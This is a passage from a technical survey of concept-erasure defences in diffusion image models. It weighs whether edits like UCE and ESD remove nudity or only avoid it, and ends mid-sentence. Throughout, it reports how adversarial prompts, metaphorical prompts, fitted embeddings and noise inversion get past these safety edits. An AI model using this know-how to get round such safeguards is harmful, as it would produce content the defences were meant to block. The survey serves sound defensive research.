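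SDXL also has a path that avoids cross-attention. The second encoder produces one vector that summarises the whole prompt, and the model adds it to the U-Net's noise-level embedding. An edit limited to the key and value matrices leaves this path unchanged. Because the vector summarises the whole prompt, it might preserve an implied meaning. It is unclear how much nudity gets through this way, because the measurements below come from other models.

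Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) has three text encoders, and FLUX.1, a model family from Black Forest Labs, has two. Both include T5, a language model trained only on text. Unlike CLIP's text encoder, T5 computes every vector from the whole prompt, so a word's meaning can also spread to the vectors before it. Removing that word's vector therefore probably leaves more of its meaning behind. FLUX.1 also accepts up to 512 text tokens instead of 77, so users have more room to describe something without naming it.

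### Joint attention

SD3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. In place of separate cross-attention and self-attention layers, they use joint attention, in which image positions and text tokens all influence one another. Let $x$ be the vectors for the image positions and $h$ those for the text tokens. In the basic form of the layer, each kind of vector has its own matrices, and the layer stacks the results:

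$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} W_Q\,x \\ W'_Q\,h \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} W_K\,x \\ W'_K\,h \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} W_V\,x \\ W'_V\,h \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer then applies the same softmax formula, and its output updates both $x$ and $h$. The vector for "rain" changes as the picture of a wet street forms.

UCE's formula requires a fixed embedding $c_i$ for each erased word. But after the first joint-attention layer, the vector for a word depends on the rest of the prompt, the noise level and the unfinished picture, so no single embedding can be used in the formula. The embedding layers receive the text encoders' output before joint attention begins, so the vectors there do not yet depend on the picture.

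Sun and colleagues note that such models have no explicit cross-attention layers, so they follow UCE's developers in editing embedding layers instead. These layers are linear projections, so the geometry described in the previous section still applies. But while a U-Net has many key and value matrices to edit, here the whole edit has to be made at the model's input.

Methods that compare predictions should be easier to transfer to newer models. SD3 and FLUX.1 predict a velocity, a direction from noise towards the image, instead of the noise. Kil and colleagues found that they could subtract and combine velocity predictions in much the same way as noise predictions. SLD and ESD rely on this kind of subtraction, so their formulas have a natural counterpart in the newer models. But the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u loses its original meaning there, because a joint-attention layer handles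 both the text and the image.

### Measurements on SD3 and FLUX

Sun and colleagues tested nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 dev, the public-weights version of FLUX that researchers use most often. The table shows the attack success rates, which include ESD only for FLUX.

| Model | I2P, version 1.4 | I2P, FLUX | Ring-A-Bell, version 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
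| No defence | 52% | 44% | 98% | 93% |
| UCE | 24% | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| ESD | – | 23% | – | 61% |

UCE removed 54% of the failures on I2P in the older model but only 32% in FLUX. On Ring-A-Bell, the reduction fell from 60% to 40%. The paper's own method, which rotates the weights instead of adding to them, weakened even more. Its failure rate on Ring-A-Bell was 5% in the older model, without any training against adversarial prompts, and 43% in FLUX. That was still the lowest rate of the four erasure methods tested on FLUX. Edits designed for cross-attention seem to weaken when developers move them to the embedding layers, though this evidence comes from one paper and one FLUX model.

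On FLUX, ESD did better than UCE on I2P prompts and slightly worse on Ring-A-Bell prompts. It also damaged image quality more, with an FID of 55.43 compared with 30.41 for UCE. Which method is better on FLUX therefore depends on whether the threat is an ordinary user or an attacker, and on how much quality loss a provider will accept.

On Kil and colleagues' 60 sexual prompts from I2P, the undefended SD3 produced 6 full violations (10%) and FLUX.1 dev produced 3 (5%), compared with 17 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SD3 and FLUX rates are in line with the 3% to 16% that *InGuard* reports for newer models. Sun and colleagues' 44% for FLUX on the same kind of prompt is far higher, presumably because their detector also counts nudity that the vision-language model rated as partial, and because the prompts differ.

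I2P produces so few failures on these models without a defence that it can hardly separate good defences from bad ones. On SD3, UCE reduced the number of failures from 6 to 4 and RECE reduced it to 1, but differences this small could be chance.

Kil and colleagues used 100 sexual prompts from MJA, a set of metaphorical prompts written to get past filters. These prompts are both implicit and adversarial, and unlike many machine-searched prompts, they consist of meaningful language. The undefended SD3 produced full violations for 49 of them and FLUX.1 dev for 38, so the newer models' low violation rates on I2P do not extend to metaphorical prompts like these.

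UCE reduced the number on SD3 only from 49 to 45, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence so far that neutralising words does little against prompts that only imply the content, and it comes from a model with three text encoders and no separate cross-attention. RECE reduced the number to 15, and only 2 of its 100 images lacked a recognisable person, so this time damage does not explain the improvement. Metaphorical prompts can therefore get past one text-side edit and largely fail against another on the same model.

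## Whether the concept is removed or only avoided

A prompt can get past an edit only if the edited model can still generate the unwanted concept. Good results on a fixed set of prompts, such as ESD-u's on I2P, can't show whether the model has lost the concept or has only stopped producing it for those prompts.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, gave names to these two possibilities. Guidance-based avoidance leaves the concept in the model but changes where a prompt leads. Destruction-based removal makes the concept itself unlikely. (This Lu is not the one who led the work on MACE. Gandikota, who led the work on ESD and UCE, is a co-author.)

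Suppose again that a developer has erased rain, and let $R$ be the set of pictures that show rain. The concept is removed if $P_\theta(R \mid c)$ is small for every prompt embedding $c$, and only avoided if it is small for the embedding of "rain" but not for every other $c$.

If the model only avoids rain, another input should bring it back, such as an unusual embedding or a partly generated picture in which rain has begun to form. The word "rain" should no longer steer the model toward any particular picture, so the pictures that replace rain should vary, and pictures of other subjects should get only slightly worse.

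If the edit has removed rain from the model, no input should bring it back. The word "rain" still steers the model towards rainy pictures, which it can no longer draw, so it should produce the nearest thing it can, perhaps fog. Snow and puddles would probably become less likely too, because lowering the probability of one kind of picture tends to lower that of similar ones.

### The input-filtering hypothesis

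In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) argued that erasure methods do something like avoid the concept rather than remove it. They tested the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023, and hypothesized that all seven act like filters on the input. Developers had tested their methods on the unwanted word and related prompts, so other inputs might still produce the concept.

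The researchers used textual inversion, a technique originally meant to give a model a new "word" for something in a user's own pictures. They kept each edited model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model's noise predictions fitted example pictures of the erased concept. They then used this vector in the prompt in place of a word.

The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten kinds of object. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 without erasure, the share was 77.9%.

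| Method | Prompt with the object's name | Prompt with the fitted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| SLD, medium | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Negative prompts and SLD don't change the weights, so they cannot have removed anything from the model, and with a fitted embedding both scored about as high as the unedited model. ESD and UCE do change the weights, but they still reached about three quarters of the unedited model's score. The ESD models were ESD-u, which edits the image layers, so editing those layers had not removed the objects either.

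The results behind these averages varied widely between objects. With a fitted embedding, UCE's model drew a recognisable French horn 99.4% of the time but a recognisable golf ball only 18.6%. Forget-Me-Not's models never produced a recognisable church or English springer. Pham and colleagues note that some of the few models that resisted the test also drew unrelated subjects poorly.

The same test brought back artists' styles, the faces of two film actors and nudity, so the result extends beyond harmless objects. For nudity, the researchers added the fitted vector to every I2P prompt. Averaged over the seven methods, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet counted rose from about a quarter of the original model's count to 1.7 times that count. The original model ran on the plain prompts, many of which have nothing to do with sex, so the second figure doesn't mean that the edited models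 produced nudity more readily than the original.

Pham and colleagues also found that embeddings fitted to models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased produced that style in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took this as evidence that erasure had moved the concept to new embeddings. A simpler explanation is that these embeddings already produced the style before the edit and the edit missed them. That would fit the geometry of UCE's edits.

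### Can fitting create a concept the model never had?

If a fitted embedding could make any model draw anything, its success would not be evidence that the concept survived erasure. Pham and colleagues ran two controls to check for this.

In one experiment, researchers fitted vectors to four film characters in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also searched LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, and found many pictures of two of the characters but few or none of the other two. Fitting worked much better for the two characters with many pictures.

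The other control was cleaner because the researchers chose the training data themselves. They trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Fitting a vector for zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

The controls make it unlikely that the vectors supplied whole pictures. A fitted vector contains only a few hundred numbers, far too few to describe every detail of a church, so the model has to supply most of it. But the researchers show sample pictures without giving success rates, and worse results in the controls do not rule out occasional successes. A model may also assemble an unfamiliar thing from familiar parts. Nudity would be a hard case for such a control, because a model trained without nude images would still have been trained on images of faces, bare arms and swimwear.

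### Probing with embeddings, pictures and noise

Lu and colleagues used several kinds of tests because a model that resists one might fail another. They erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested RECE and STEREO, which look for inputs that still produce the concept and erase those as well. They also tested gradient ascent, which attempts removal more directly than the other methods. It reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's prediction error on pictures of the concept.

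Their probes measure different things:

- A fitted embedding tests whether any input vector still leads to the concept.
- A searched prompt, from UnlearnDiffAtk, tests whether a string of tokens does.
- A masked image tests whether the model can fill a hole in a picture of the concept.
- An unfinished image tests whether the edited model completes the concept after the original model has made the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps.
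- Added noise tests whether the concept reappears when random disturbances push the picture off its usual path.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row is for concepts that the researchers had not erased, so higher is better there.

| Input | No erasure | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | – | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
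| Fitted embedding | – | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Searched prompt | – | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Masked image | 77.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Unfinished image, 5 steps | 78.0% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 36.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Unfinished image, 10 steps | 78.0% | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Added noise | – | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
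| Unrelated concepts | – | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x behave as the avoidance account predicts. Models edited with either method almost never generate the concept from its name but do so most of the time from a fitted embedding, and the edits do little harm to other concepts. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing the concept, but its score on unrelated concepts is much lower.

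That damage doesn't fully explain why gradient ascent resists the probes. Models erased with gradient ascent still produced recognisable images of unrelated concepts about half the time. If the erased concept had been damaged only as much as the unrelated ones, a fitted embedding should have recovered it far more often than 0.6% of the time.

RECE is hard to classify as removal or avoidance. It did about as well as gradient ascent on searched prompts, which alone would suggest removal, but a fitted embedding brought the concept back in 58.2% of images. STEREO resisted both kinds of input, but it completed the concept in 21.2% of images when the original model had made the first ten steps. Lu and colleagues accept that the division between avoidance and removal is not absolute.

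ESD-u's ranking is also uncertain. Its rate with a fitted embedding is less than half of UCE's here, but the two were level in the 2023 study. Each team trained its own ESD-u models and used different settings to fit the embeddings, so how much of an object survives may depend on the details of the edit as well as on the method.

### How far to trust each probe

The masked-image accuracies are weak evidence. The mask covered only about a fifth of the image, and the classifier received the whole image, so it could recognise a church from the visible part even if the model had filled the masked area with sky. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to compare only the filled area with the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u's score was slightly lower, and so better, than gradient ascent's, which the two accounts would not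 lead us to expect.

The noise probe's 21.9% success rate on UCE's models may be due as much to repeated tries as to the noise. For each prompt, the researchers generated 24 images with various amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Without the extra noise, UCE's models generated the concept from its name 4.4% of the time. If every prompt had that chance and the tries were independent, 24 tries without added noise would produce at least one success about 66% of the time.

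The paper's appendix compares two schedulers. The concept almost never came back with the usual deterministic scheduler, but a common one that adds random noise at each step brought it back in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. This result may matter more to ordinary users, because many people who run these models themselves can choose such a scheduler from a menu. It is unclear from the paper, though, whether these figures also come from the best of several images.

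Of the probes, the one that uses unfinished images is closest to what may happen with an implicit prompt. As described earlier, a phrase might get past an edit by suggesting a rough outline that the image layers then complete. The results support the idea that the layers can complete such an outline, at least for objects and styles. After the original model had made only a tenth of the steps, UCE's models completed a recognisable concept 42.7% of the time. With a real implicit prompt, however, the edited model has to make the first steps itself, and the probe doesn't test whether those steps would produce the outline.

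Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept as the edit grew stronger. Models edited with gradient ascent often settled on one consistent replacement, while those edited with either version of ESD produced more varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. They warn that avoidance can produce a consistent replacement too. A UCE edit that maps an artist's name to "art", for example, would do this without removing anything.

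### Rebuilding an erased picture from noise

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, studied the starting noise instead of the prompt. They took a picture of an erased concept and ran the denoising process backwards through the edited model to find noise from which the model would rebuild the picture. They argued that if a model had lost the concept, no likely starting noise should produce a good copy. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including nudity.

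They measured the quality of the copies by PSNR, a score in decibels that is higher when two pictures match more closely. To judge whether the noise was likely, they calculated its probability under the normal distribution from which Stable Diffusion draws its starting noise. They then compared pictures of the erased concept, $E$, with ordinary photographs, $R$:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E, \mathcal{N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(R, \mathcal{N})}$$

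The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. Here it compares the log-probabilities of the recovered noise with those of fresh random noise, $\mathcal{N}$. A value near 1 means that noise for the erased concept is about as unusual as noise for ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should give a much larger value.

| Concept | $d$, ESD | $d$, no erasure | PSNR, ESD | PSNR, no erasure |
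|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.45 | 1.37 | 34.24 | 34.21 |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.76 | 27.27 | 27.61 |
| Church | 2.00 | 2.06 | 28.76 | 28.71 |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.98 | 28.93 | 28.97 |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.17 | 32.47 | 32.47 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 31.41 | 31.41 |

ESD made almost no difference. For nudity, UCE scored 1.37 and 34.22, also nearly the same as the unedited model's scores, and a detector found nudity in every rebuilt picture for all the methods tested. Rusanovsky and colleagues could rebuild a single picture from ten very different starting points, so blocking one would achieve little.

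The near-identical scores may mean that erasure left the concepts intact, or that the measure cannot detect removal. The recovered noise has 16,384 numbers and, like the starting latents in *M-ErasureBench*, can already contain much of the picture, so a model might rebuild an image that it would never produce from a typed prompt. The value of $d$ also differs far more between concepts than between edited and unedited models, so it seems to depend mainly on the kind of picture.

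Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether the method was so powerful that it could rebuild any picture. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and tried to rebuild the result from noise. The copy was much worse, with a PSNR of 15 decibels compared with 26.3 for the intact picture, and its starting noise was less likely. The method therefore doesn't rebuild all pictures equally well. But shuffled squares don't resemble any natural picture, while a church resembles other buildings that the model can draw. A control like the one with the missing zeros would have been more informative.

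Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of whether noise is suitable, because all-zero noise has the highest probability density but the model produces poor images from it. Even if suitable noise has a high likelihood, a random sample has practically no chance of matching its exact 16,384 numbers. The result shows that the edited model can form such a picture, but not how often it would do so for a user.

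### Evidence on nudity

Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, so their results do not show whether UCE and ESD-x avoid it the same way they avoid churches. Two papers from 2026 examine this more directly.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared the original model's internal signals for a concept, such as a cat, with those for a harmless replacement, such as a dog. They used the difference to make a fixed signal, which they added to the edited model while it ran, without changing the prompt or the weights. They tested only prompts from which the edited model no longer drew the concept. For nudity, the rate at which a detector found the concept rose to 48% for ESD-u, 59% for UCE, 71% for ESD-x and 77% for MACE. With a random signal of comparable size, the rate was at most 6%.

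The added signal was the same at every position in the picture, so it could not have specified where to place an arm or a leg. This suggests the edited models could still form bodies. But the signal came from the original model, contained information about the target, and could produce a concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited models had retained.

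Their success rates are also probably too high. The table gives the better of two runs for each case, and the researchers had used some test results when designing the procedure. When they fixed the procedure in advance and repeated it for cats erased with UCE, the success rate was about 15% (7 of 48 images), compared with 76% in the original table. Detectors also accepted some fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

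Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, treats removal as a matter of degree. If $E$ is the set of pictures that show the concept, the depth of erasure is

$$B(E) = -\log P_\theta(x \in E).$$

A concept that appears in 1% of pictures has a depth of about 4.6, and rarer concepts have greater depths. Because direct sampling cannot measure very rare events, Zhu estimates the depth from the smallest push that would steer the model's denoising to the concept. For nudity, the estimates were close to 0 for SLD, 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD-x and 224.5 for RECE. A separate detector gave the same order under ordinary sampling, finding the most nudity for SLD and the least for RECE.

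Zhu acknowledges that only the order of the depths means much. Taken literally, a depth of 224.5 would correspond to a probability of about 1 in $10^{97}$, but the separate detector still found nudity in 1.4% of RECE's images.

The calculation also uses a prompt that names the concept. A low depth shows that this prompt still brings the model close to the concept, and a high depth shows that it no longer does. A high depth could therefore result from avoidance as well as removal. This may be why RECE has a high depth here even though fitted embeddings recovered objects from it in the 2025 study. Zhu also found that some models with a high depth remained vulnerable to text attacks.

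### From surviving knowledge to typed prompts

These results make it hard to argue that UCE or ESD permanently removes concepts. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure after training gives a "false sense of security". That is fair when someone has the weights, but the evidence does not establish it for a hosted service that accepts only text.

All of these probes require access that a person typing prompts into a website doesn't have. Fitted embeddings and rebuilt pictures require the model's weights and example images. Unfinished images and added signals require the original model as well, and the noise probe requires control over the denoising steps. Even the searched prompts, which are text, were found using the weights.

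The 2025 table gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to reach a surviving concept with a typed prompt than with a fitted embedding. A prompt is limited to tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while an embedding can take any value. The success rate fell from 71.2% with a fitted embedding to 26.8% with a searched prompt for UCE, and from 58.2% to 7.2% for RECE. A longer search might have raised the lower figures, but they suggest that much of what survives in these models is hard to reach by typing, even for someone trying to reach it.

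Unlike the inputs found by a search, an ordinary user's implicit prompt has not been optimised against the model. It may recover less of an erased concept than a search does, or it may succeed where the search failed, through an association that the model learned in training. If the concept survives erasure, an implicit prompt could still produce it, but only tests with typed prompts can show how often this happens.

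Resisting every probe wouldn't prove that a concept had been removed either. Lu and colleagues show cases in which added noise made a model generate a church again after a fitted embedding and a searched prompt had both failed, including in models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO. Those two methods resisted the probes best on average, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Erasing nudity could do more damage, because the model still has to draw clothed people.

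## Defences that widen what is erased on the text side

If other inputs still make an edited model produce the erased concept, a developer can look for those inputs and erase them too. Some newer defences repeat a quick edit of the cross-attention weights, some train the model against an automated search for such inputs, and some retrain the text encoder to change how it interprets whole groups of prompts.

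### Repeating the closed-form edit

RECE, from 2024, starts with an edit like UCE's and then looks for what the edit missed. It searches for an embedding $c'$ from which the edited matrices produce the output that the original ones gave for the erased word $e$. Because the matrices are linear, this is a least-squares problem much like UCE's own:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i c' - W_i^{\text{old}} e\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

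The sum runs over the key and value matrices, and the second term stops the embedding from becoming very long. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c' = \left(\mu I + \sum_i W_i^\top W_i\right)^{-1} \sum_i W_i^\top W_i^{\text{old}} e.$$

RECE erases $c'$ as if it were another unwanted word, then searches again with the new matrices. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that RECE uses three such embeddings and takes about three seconds.

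More rounds don't necessarily extend the erasure to new phrases. In the invented rain example, the first edit left a matrix that multiplies the first number by 0.09. If $\mu$ is negligible, the search finds (11, 0), which is "rain" again at eleven times the length. Erasing it removes what was left of the signal for "rain", but the signal for the umbrella sentence falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, because both edits act in the same direction. If the target is the output for an empty prompt, the same algebra shows that the search finds a weighted sum of the erased word's embedding and the empty prompt's. Later rounds would then still miss a phrase whose embedding points elsewhere.

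*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later defence, tested UCE and RECE on nudity. RECE lowered the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell, whose search doesn't use the defended model, from 33% to 13%. But it made little difference to the two attacks that search with the edited weights, lowering UnlearnDiffAtk's rate from 80% to 73% and P4D's from 94% to 87%. Erasing a few more embeddings evidently leaves others for attacks that search with those weights to find.

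The calculation for the rain example doesn't explain why RECE did so much better than UCE on Kil and colleagues' metaphorical prompts. A real edit may disturb the weights more widely than the example suggests.

### Training against a search

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. In general form, the defender wants to solve

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{c' \in A} E(\theta, c') + \beta\, U(\theta)\right].$$

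Here $E$ measures how readily a model with weights $\theta$ produces the concept from the input $c'$, and $A$ is the set of inputs that the search may try. $U$ measures the harm to everything else, and $\beta$ sets how much that harm counts. Nobody can solve this exactly, so the defender alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and searches for an input that still produces the concept, and the second trains the weights against that input.

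The search needs a measure of success that is cheaper than generating pictures. Several methods take a picture of the concept, add noise, and check how well the edited model predicts the noise when $c'$ is its text input:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(c') = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2\right]$$

A small error means that $c'$ works as a good description of the picture for the model. Textual inversion minimises the same quantity, so the defender is in effect training against the fitted embeddings that brought erased concepts back in the previous section. Estimating $L_{\text{adv}}$ accurately requires many noise levels and many runs of the U-Net, so the search takes a lot of compute.

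Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO are early methods of this kind. Receler trains small added modules and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. AdvUnlearn usually changes the text encoder and draws fresh noise at every step of every search. STEREO first searches thoroughly for fitted embeddings, then erases what it found.

### Keeping the search near the concept

Yin and colleagues wanted to make the search cheaper. A search that uses a single noise sample is fast, but they found that its embeddings produced images less like the concept than those from a search with many samples. A defender who trains against such embeddings is erasing the wrong thing. Their method, S-GRACE, therefore adds a term that keeps the search close to the concept's meaning:

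$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(1 - \cos(T(c_e),\, T(c'))\right)$$

Here $T$ is the original text encoder, and $c_e$ and $c'$ are the token vectors that enter it. The cosine is 1 when the encoder's outputs for the two point in the same direction. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the finished model 74% of the time without this term and 13% of the time with it. Making the term's weight five times as large raised the rate to 37%, probably because the search then stays too close to the original word to find anything new.

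S-GRACE then trains a copy of the encoder, $T_\theta$, to reduce

$$\left[1 + \cos(T(c_e), T_\theta(c'))\right] + \alpha\left[1 - \cos(T(c'), T_\theta(c'))\right] + \beta\,\lVert T(c_a) - T_\theta(c_a)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over several embeddings. The first term pushes the found input away from the concept. The second pulls it back towards its own original meaning, so that it ends up near the concept rather than anywhere at all. For a painter's style, the compromise might be a similar style by nobody in particular. The third term protects harmless prompts $c_a$, built from keywords that often accompany the concept. A language model suggests these keywords, and its choice matters. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with a smaller model, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 24%.

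The table gives their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column of rates covers 142 human-written I2P prompts, most of which produce nudity in the undefended model. A higher CLIP score is better.

| Method | Human-written | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 14.0% | 26.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 30.12 | 40 min |
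| RECE | 15.5% | 13.4% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 30.95 | under 1 min |
| Receler | 26.8% | 1.1% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 31.02 | 90 min |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 29.30 | 19.5 h |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 7.8% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 30.23 | 40 min |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 29.44 | 4 min |

S-GRACE failed on only 3 of the 142 human-written prompts and STEREO on 5, too small a difference to rank them. Only Receler did better than ESD on every attack but worse on the human-written prompts. Yin and colleagues took some of these figures from earlier papers, so that comparison is rough. If it holds, a defence that resists inputs found by search may still fail on ordinary sentences.

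A defence that resists one search can also fail against another. When the same researchers attacked some of these models with fitted embeddings, they succeeded 59.9% of the time against S-GRACE and 57.8% against AdvUnlearn, but only 5.6% against STEREO, which had trained on embeddings of this kind. They think their attack finds better embeddings than S-GRACE's quick search because it uses far more samples.

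How well S-GRACE works also depends on the concept. For violence, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it nearly 40% of the time. The embeddings S-GRACE found during training produced images that did not closely match the concept, so the method had again been training against the wrong inputs.

Researchers also tested S-GRACE once on a newer model, SDXL, using all of the I2P prompts. The detector found nudity for 11.3% of the prompts without a defence, 10.3% with ESD and 5.4% with S-GRACE. The researchers edited only the first of SDXL's two text encoders, so the second still passed its original vectors to the image model, which may account for some of the remaining failures.

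### Choosing a better target

Li and colleagues changed what the model learns to move away from. They first measured how erasing "nudity" with ESD affected the noise predictions for related words. The predictions changed a lot for a close synonym but hardly at all for three more loosely related words. They argue that these words form a cluster and that "nudity" lies some distance from its centre, so moving away from that word leaves much of the cluster untouched.

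Their method, AEGIS, runs two searches during training. One finds an adversarial input $c_{\text{adv}}$, from which the edited model still predicts what the original did for the erased word. The other finds a target embedding $c'$. The original model's prediction for $c'$ should be close both to its own prediction for the erased word and to the edited model's. AEGIS then trains the U-Net with ESD's formula, putting $c_{\text{adv}}$ and $c'$ where ESD has the word itself:

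$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{adv}}, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The researchers only assume that such a target lies at the centre of the concept, but using it does seem to help. When they added only the new target to ESD, the failure rate on ordinary prompts fell from 20.4% to 6.4%, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 76.1% to 26.1%. The first result matters more for implicit prompts, which nobody had optimised against the model.

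AEGIS protects other content without using any examples of it. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$ the distance that the weights have already moved from the originals. If a training step would move them further away, which happens when $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle$ is negative, the method replaces $g_e$ with

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

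At $\omega = 1$, the step keeps only the part perpendicular to $g_r$, so to a first approximation the weights change without getting further from the originals. At $\omega = 0$, it is an ordinary erasing step. AEGIS keeps $\omega$ small at the start, when the model still has to learn the erasure. The assumption is that a model whose weights stay close to the originals will draw other things much as before. Keeping the weights close also avoids choosing harmless examples, some of which might teach the model the erased concept again.

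In the paper's main nudity test, P4D succeeded against AEGIS 12.1% of the time, UnlearnDiffAtk 8.5% and Ring-A-Bell 3.5%. FID, where lower is better, rose from 16.7 to 17.4. The paper's comparison with AdvUnlearn needs caution because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against that version of AdvUnlearn 64.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% for AdvUnlearn in Yin and colleagues' test. Some of this gap may come from other differences in settings, but it suggests that the text encoder is a good place for adversarial training.

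### Moving unsafe prompts to safe places

Because a text encoder isn't linear, retraining it can in principle change the umbrella sentence's embedding without changing the desert sentence's, which UCE's linear edit can't do. How well this works for other sentences depends on what the encoder learns from its training prompts.

Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, introduced, trains the encoder on 6,911 pairs of sexual and harmless prompts. For each sexual prompt with embedding $u$, the program picks the harmless prompt whose embedding $s$ is least similar to it. Even these harmless embeddings turned out to point slightly towards "nudity", so it subtracts some of that direction:

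$$t = s - a\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the original embedding of "nudity" and $a$ is a fixed amount. Training then reduces a weighted sum of three losses. The first moves each sexual prompt's new embedding $\tilde u$ to its target, and the second gives "nudity" the direction of the empty prompt, $c_0$:

$$L_u = 1 - \cos(\tilde u, t), \qquad L_n = 1 - \cos(\tilde n, c_0)$$

The second loss alone would be plain embedding neutralisation. The third keeps harmless embeddings near their old positions:

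$$L_s = \left[1 - \cos(\tilde s, s)\right] + \left[1 - \cos\left(\tilde s + a\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert},\, s\right)\right]$$

The second bracket is smallest when the new embedding has lost some of its component along the nudity direction. Ahn and Jung intend this to keep the embeddings of clearly harmless prompts close to the originals and let those of ambiguous prompts change more.

On I2P, which was not used in the training, NudeNet detected 851 exposed body parts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 105 for ESD, 27 for AdvUnlearn and 16 for DES. Many of these body parts are not sexual. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits leaves 369 for the original model, 28 for ESD, 4 for AdvUnlearn and 1 for DES. This is strong evidence that retraining the encoder helps with prompts that people write for themselves, though I2P contains few of the deliberate metaphors that defeated UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.

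The paper's best-known result is that DES cut the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 78.0% to 0.52%. DES was trained only on readable sentences, so all four attacks were new to it. But the attack prompts came from published lists, and nobody had searched for them using DES's own weights. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18.3% of the time when run against the edited model itself, about the same as against AdvUnlearn (19.7%).

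Fitted embeddings succeeded against DES only 5.8% of the time, but this is hard to interpret because the same attack succeeded only 35.1% of the time on the undefended model. It also succeeded only 6.2% of the time against AdvUnlearn, far below the 57.8% that Yin and colleagues measured with a stronger version. Until somebody tests DES with that version, we can't tell whether it resists this attack.

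### Making two groups of prompts indistinguishable

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), from Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, doesn't assign each unsafe prompt a target. A small network called the discriminator, $D$, looks at single token vectors and estimates the probability that each came from a prompt with nudity. The encoder learns to fool it. With $h^c$ for token vectors from prompts with the concept and $h^a$ for those from harmless versions of the same scenes, the encoder's loss is

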